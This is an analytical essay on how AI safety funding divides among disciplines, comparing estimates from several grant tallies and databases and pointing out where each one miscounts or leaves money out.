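|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | $6.56M spent in 2016, plus three other years | Field of work | Grant abstracts and websites |
| LessWrong user, October 2024 | $28M from Open Philanthropy in 2024 | Research agenda | Mostly the grants' names |
| Effective Altruism Forum writer | $34.2M from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 | Cause area | Grantees' websites |
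| Genealogy, July 2026 | $680.0M in itemised grants up to June 2026 | Research agenda | The writer's reading of each source |

### The first years

In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did almost all AI safety work, and together they spent $1.75 million. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had AI safety projects. It forecast $10.5 million for 2017.

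These totals include companies' spending on their own safety researchers as well as grants, and they count money in the year the work was done. The Centre categorized the Future of Life Institute's grants from their abstracts and other projects from their websites, then drew a pie chart for each year. It warned that some projects might be in the wrong category but thought the largest amounts were right.

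The 2014 money is the easiest to connect with disciplines because FHI and MIRI each accounted for roughly half of it. FHI worked mainly on macrostrategy, which is broad reasoning about humanity's long-term future and the risks to it. MIRI had a technical agenda with little emphasis on deep learning, and the genealogy describes its work from 2013 on as formal mathematics. So nearly half of the money probably went to mathematics and much of the rest to philosophy, with very little for machine learning. The philosophy share is less certain because FHI also did some technical work.

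By 2016 the share for strategy had fallen, because strategy budgets grew by only about 20 percent that year while total spending doubled. If strategy received half of the money in 2014, its 2016 share was roughly 16 to 30 percent. The lower figure assumes that strategy received none of the growth in 2015. The higher figure assumes that it received half, which is the most it could have received, since the Centre attributes most of that growth to MIRI and to companies. MIRI's budget alone was $1.75 million, or 27 percent of total spending in 2016.

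Part of machine learning's rise came from the higher cost of employing researchers at companies. The Centre assumed that a safety researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At that rate, four researchers at Google DeepMind cost $1.2 million, more than two thirds of MIRI's budget, and MIRI employed seven research fellows. The Centre thought that the move of several researchers from MIRI and FHI to companies had raised spending much more than output.

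The genealogy seems to show an even larger shift. It groups macrostrategy, agent foundations, value learning and forecasting as "foundations and strategy", a family that falls from 67 percent of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026. These percentages count events such as papers and new organisations, not dollars, and are easy to misread as a decline of philosophy. The first period has only nine events, so 67 percent is six of them. If the later share refers to the 82 non-financial events recorded for 2024–2026, 6 percent is about five. In that case the family had nearly as many events in two and a half years as in the first nine years, and its share fell because everything else grew faster. The genealogy also covers recent years in much more detail.

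### Evaluations in 2024

A LessWrong user spent a few hours going through Open Philanthropy's database in October 2024. They excluded policy grants, found $28 million in technical grants for that year, and classed about $19 million of that (68 percent) as evaluations and benchmarks. The remaining $9 million or so covered interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting, field-building and other work.

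The user classified most grants from their names and expected some errors. The evaluations figure is probably more reliable than the smaller ones, because a name that mentions benchmarks is hard to misread.

Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. An Open Philanthropy staff member confirmed in a reply that the call had produced a lot of the year's technical grants. The 68 percent share therefore mostly reflects one decision about which proposals to invite, and would poorly predict the next year's share.

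The same post reported that technical funding other than evaluations had fallen by about 80 percent since 2022, which implies a total of about $45 million that year. The staff member objected that the years weren't comparable because two months of 2024 remained and some approved grants weren't on the website yet. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back this work, and that when the organisation looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. These shortages are a simpler explanation for part of the fall than a change in taste.

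The 68 percent share for evaluations also depends on which grants count as technical. Another reader pointed out that the tally omits "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", the category under which Open Philanthropy filed much of its support for training. For example, Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support* (2024) records two grants totalling $2,381,609 for the MATS training programme. Adding just those two would lower the share to 63 percent.

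Computer science probably received most of the evaluation money, though some benchmarks need experts from other fields, as in the Jena project on organic chemistry. If a quarter of the evaluation money paid for such experts (a hypothetical figure), computer science's share of the technical total would be 17 percentage points lower than if all the evaluation money were counted as computer science.

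The user also grouped the agendas by purpose. Evaluations, forecasting and field-building counted as "investment" because their benefits come later, while agendas such as interpretability and control counted as "direct" work on safety. Under this grouping, most of the money went to investment. The staff member disagreed with the reasoning because evaluation results can persuade people to put safeguards in place. The grouping doesn't show the mix of disciplines, because the investment category combines computer science research on benchmarks with training that has no research discipline.

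An older award, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), is much easier to code. Its name identifies the method, so all $14,459,002 can reasonably count as machine learning. The award is more than half the size of the user's technical total for 2024.

### Is interpretability really short of money?

The genealogy lists $1.04 million in itemised grants for interpretability, or 0.15 percent of the $680.0 million that its writer assigned to a research agenda. The writer compared the number of papers in each agenda with the number expected from its funding at the field's average number of papers per dollar. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as expected, and the writer concluded that its research had far outpaced its funding.

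The low figure reflects data collection and coding more than funding. David Bau's $1,095,017 grant from Open Philanthropy is larger than the genealogy's total for the whole agenda. Adding that grant would roughly double the total and cut the ratio from 37 to about 18.

Other interpretability funding may be counted under different labels. The genealogy counts grants to Redwood Research as funding for AI control, including $26.7 million from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund in 2021 and 2022. According to the writer, Redwood had a formal control agenda by 2023, so the label may not describe what the earlier grants paid for. General support can also pay for interpretability work, and Apollo Research planned to spend part of its startup grant that way. The genealogy counts a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability company, in a separate venture capital total.

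Confusing interpretability with AI control does little harm to a tally by discipline, because both belong to computer science and computer science's share stays the same. Missing a grant is worse because it lowers the discipline's total.

The genealogy's figure for evaluations has the opposite problem. It is $96.7 million, most of it from governments:

| Source | Evaluations money |
|---|---|
| Canadian AI safety institute | $36.5M |
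| Australian AI safety institute | $19.7M |
| US AI safety institute | $10.0M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10.0M |
| EU AI Office | $9.8M |
| AI Safety Fund | $9.2M |
| Open Philanthropy | $1.5M |

Governments account for 79 percent of this total, and some entries are the budgets of whole institutes, which may do much more than test models. Open Philanthropy's $1.5 million is far too low if the October 2024 tally is even roughly right, since that tally includes about $19 million in a single year.

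The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, manages the AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 grantees, following calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. Apollo Research is building monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, which is computer science. The California Institute of Technology is developing AI that detects biological threats, work that may also need biologists or chemists. The genealogy counts all of this money as evaluations, although the projects cover several subjects.

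### How much goes to governance?

Subtracting technical grants from total AI safety grants does not give Open Philanthropy's governance share for 2024. McAleese put its AI safety grants at $63.6 million that year, and the October 2024 tally listed $28 million in technical grants. The remaining $35.6 million includes not only governance but also training that Open Philanthropy filed elsewhere and technical grants that it published after October. The two figures also differ in date and scope.

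Using other published figures for technical work shows how unreliable the subtraction is:

| Technical figure for 2024 | Remainder from $63.6M | Apparent governance share |
|---|---|---|
| $28M, from the October 2024 tally | $35.6M | 56% |
| About $50M, Open Philanthropy's own figure | $13.6M | 21% |
| $168M, Coefficient Giving's later figure, with security and field-building | −$104.4M | Impossible |

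Calculating a governance share for 2024 would require one person to code the technical and policy grants from the same copy of the list. The LessWrong user labeled both kinds, but the post's results cover only the technical ones.

For 2023, the genealogy lists $18.4 million for governance and $24.6 million for technical safety. These seem to be Open Philanthropy's grants, because their total of $43 million is close to the $46 million the genealogy lists for that funder's AI safety work that year. Governance accounts for 43 percent of the $43 million.

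That 43 percent is probably too low, because the series appears to leave out the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The genealogy lists $3.6 million for governance in 2021, less than a tenth of the $38.92 million that Open Philanthropy awarded CSET that August. Spreading that grant evenly over its three years would add about $13 million to 2023 and raise the governance share to 56 percent. But 56 percent isn't a better estimate, because spreading out the multi-year technical grants would also raise the technical figure.

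The same omission affects the genealogy's claim that governance money grew about 46-fold between 2018 and 2023. The calculation starts from only $0.4 million, and the yearly figures in the text leave out 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million to found CSET. With that grant included, governance funding was about three times as high in 2019 as in 2023.

Older technical figures can also include governance money. The genealogy puts Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants at $43.2 million in 2017, including a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy guessed that between 35 and 90 percent of that grant supported AI governance, which would mean that $10.5 million to $27 million of that year's "technical" money was for governance.

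Open Philanthropy guessed what percentage of each of 37 grants counted as AI governance. It had made all of these grants from 2015 to 2020, at least partly for their effect on AI governance. It put 22 above 90 percent, four between 35 and 90 percent, and 11 below 35 percent. The guesses had no official role in its budgeting, but nobody outside the organisation was better placed to make them.

The list also gives good reason not to equate "governance" with "law". Only one of the 22 grants went to a law school, at UCLA. Seven went to two Washington think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the Wilson Center. Lawyers may have worked on some of the other grants, but most were more likely in political science or security studies.

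Some governance money pays for advocacy, which doesn't belong to any research discipline. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who had run an advocacy organisation estimated that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. If spending were proportional to headcount, a quarter of it would go to advocacy. The writer was arguing for more advocacy funding, and salaries may differ between the groups, so the figure is only a rough guide.

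### Field-building and broad headings

The largest category in the genealogy is field-building, with $326.1 million, or 48 percent of the money assigned to an agenda. The figure grew a lot when the writer added government programmes, especially the UK's AI safety taskforce, whose £100 million budget is about $125 million at the writer's exchange rate. Without the taskforce, field-building's share falls to 36 percent. A taskforce that employs its own researchers isn't field-building in the sense of training and events, so its budget should be coded separately.

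The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants are harder to break down because nearly all of them are general support. The Effective Altruism Forum writer looked briefly at the websites of 89 organisations and assigned each one to one or two cause areas, based on its work in the previous two years. The lowest figure for a cause area counts only organisations that clearly work mainly or entirely in it. The highest figure adds the full grants of organisations that also do other work:

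| Cause area | Lowest | Highest | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 82% | 89% | 86% |
| Biosecurity | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Various | 4% | 8% | 6% |

The ranges are narrow because few of the organisations work in more than one cause area. They don't account for misclassified organisations, although the writer would have been very surprised if corrections moved any share by more than a few percentage points. The midpoint is a convenient guess, since the method doesn't show that mixed organisations spend half of their grants on each cause.

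These figures don't give any discipline's share, and they can mislead someone looking for one. The writer mentions mathematics research among the causes outside AI, so the mathematics shown in the breakdown is the part that isn't about AI safety. The AI category includes mathematicians who work on AI alignment but doesn't separate them from everyone else in it.

The same method would give a lowest and highest share for each discipline, but the ranges would be much wider because far more organisations combine several disciplines than combine AI with biosecurity.

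The fund's headings for 2026 correspond even less closely to academic subjects. Manifund reports that the fund's main round recommended $63.13 million, with $31.22 million in a Freedom track, $13.49 million in a Main track, $8.02 million in a Fairness track and $10.40 million outside these tracks. A grant in the Fairness track could go to an ethicist, a lawyer or a software developer. Jaan Tallinn's priorities for his donations range from liability laws to safety controls built into computer hardware, so his donations would pay for both legal work and engineering.

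Manifund's database, Trace, doesn't have shares by discipline either. *Announcing Trace* describes a breakdown by cause area, so anyone who wants shares by discipline would have to recode the grants. Recoding would miss most of some funders' giving. Trace estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million in total, but it itemises only about $4 million (9 percent) of that.

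A tally of 2026 started now would also miss several of the year's largest grants. By mid-October, Coefficient Giving's two public lists showed $286.9 million for 2026. Manifund found that the lists omitted three awards Coefficient Giving had announced: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute. These total at least $240 million. The Resolution and Redwood grants would probably add mostly to computer science. The grant to Tsimerman's institute is about 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year, but it could be most of the year's identifiable funding for mathematics.

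### A fund that recruits by discipline

The Alignment Project is unusual because its organisers set out to attract several disciplines. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched it in July 2025 with money from governments, companies and foundations, and offers up to £1 million per project. UK AISI argues that alignment will need contributions from fields such as cognitive science and learning theory (the mathematics of how machines learn from data). Its *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* included research areas in information theory and other fields, and favoured areas that its writers thought the AI safety community underrated.

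The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The organisers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5 percent of applications. Total funding, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, has reached £27 million, about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025.

UK AISI says the 60 projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and more, but doesn't say how many belong to each. Its descriptions of individual projects show that the range is real. For example, economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project that uses the economics of rules, incentives and information to study how to control AI systems, including what a system should remember or deliberately forget. The project is economics by its methods and its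 leaders' training, and its readers will probably include economists.

A project at Stanford is harder to classify. Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist, and Surya Ganguli are testing a way to train AI models whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the results easier to predict. A tally based on researchers' training would count Silverstein's part as physics, while one based on method would count the project as machine learning.

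Other Stanford projects involve additional departments. Stanford MS&E's *MSE faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. John Duchi, who works in statistics and electrical engineering, leads the project, and his collaborators Benjamin Van Roy and Ramesh Johari are in the department of management science and engineering. Van Roy also has his own project to model mathematically how training can produce a dangerous AI system.

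These examples can't show each discipline's share of the whole fund, because the organisers chose some of them to illustrate its range. But UK AISI has published a full list of awardees, and Manifund includes the institute among Trace's sources. Two people working as fast as the undergraduates in the Singapore study could code all 60 projects in an afternoon, which would produce the first tally by discipline for a substantial AI safety fund.

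Even a good tally of this fund's grants wouldn't represent the field, because the fund looked for areas that others had neglected. Coding the 800 applications as well could be more informative. If economists received few grants elsewhere but their applications here succeeded as often as computer scientists' did, that would suggest that few economists had applied to the other funders or that those funders hadn't invited them.

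### The best figure for each field

In the table below, the percentages for machine learning and governance are shares of the 2023 technical and governance funding in the genealogy, so they leave out field-building and other categories. No figure in the table measures a discipline's share of AI safety funding.

| Field | Best figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 57% ($24.6M) | Technical research agendas, which include some mathematics and other computer science |
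| Governance and law | 43% ($18.4M) | The governance agenda, apparently without CSET. No figure exists for law alone |
| Philosophy | None | Only individual grants are available, such as the $1,433,000 that paid mainly for the Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship |
| Economics | None | At least one of the Alignment Project's 60 projects is in economics. Epoch AI's $68M renewal covers new economics programmes but has no published split |
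| Other: biology | 7% to 8% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants | Biosecurity as a cause area, which also includes policy work |
| Other: mathematics | None | The $10M for Tsimerman's institute is the clearest recent grant |
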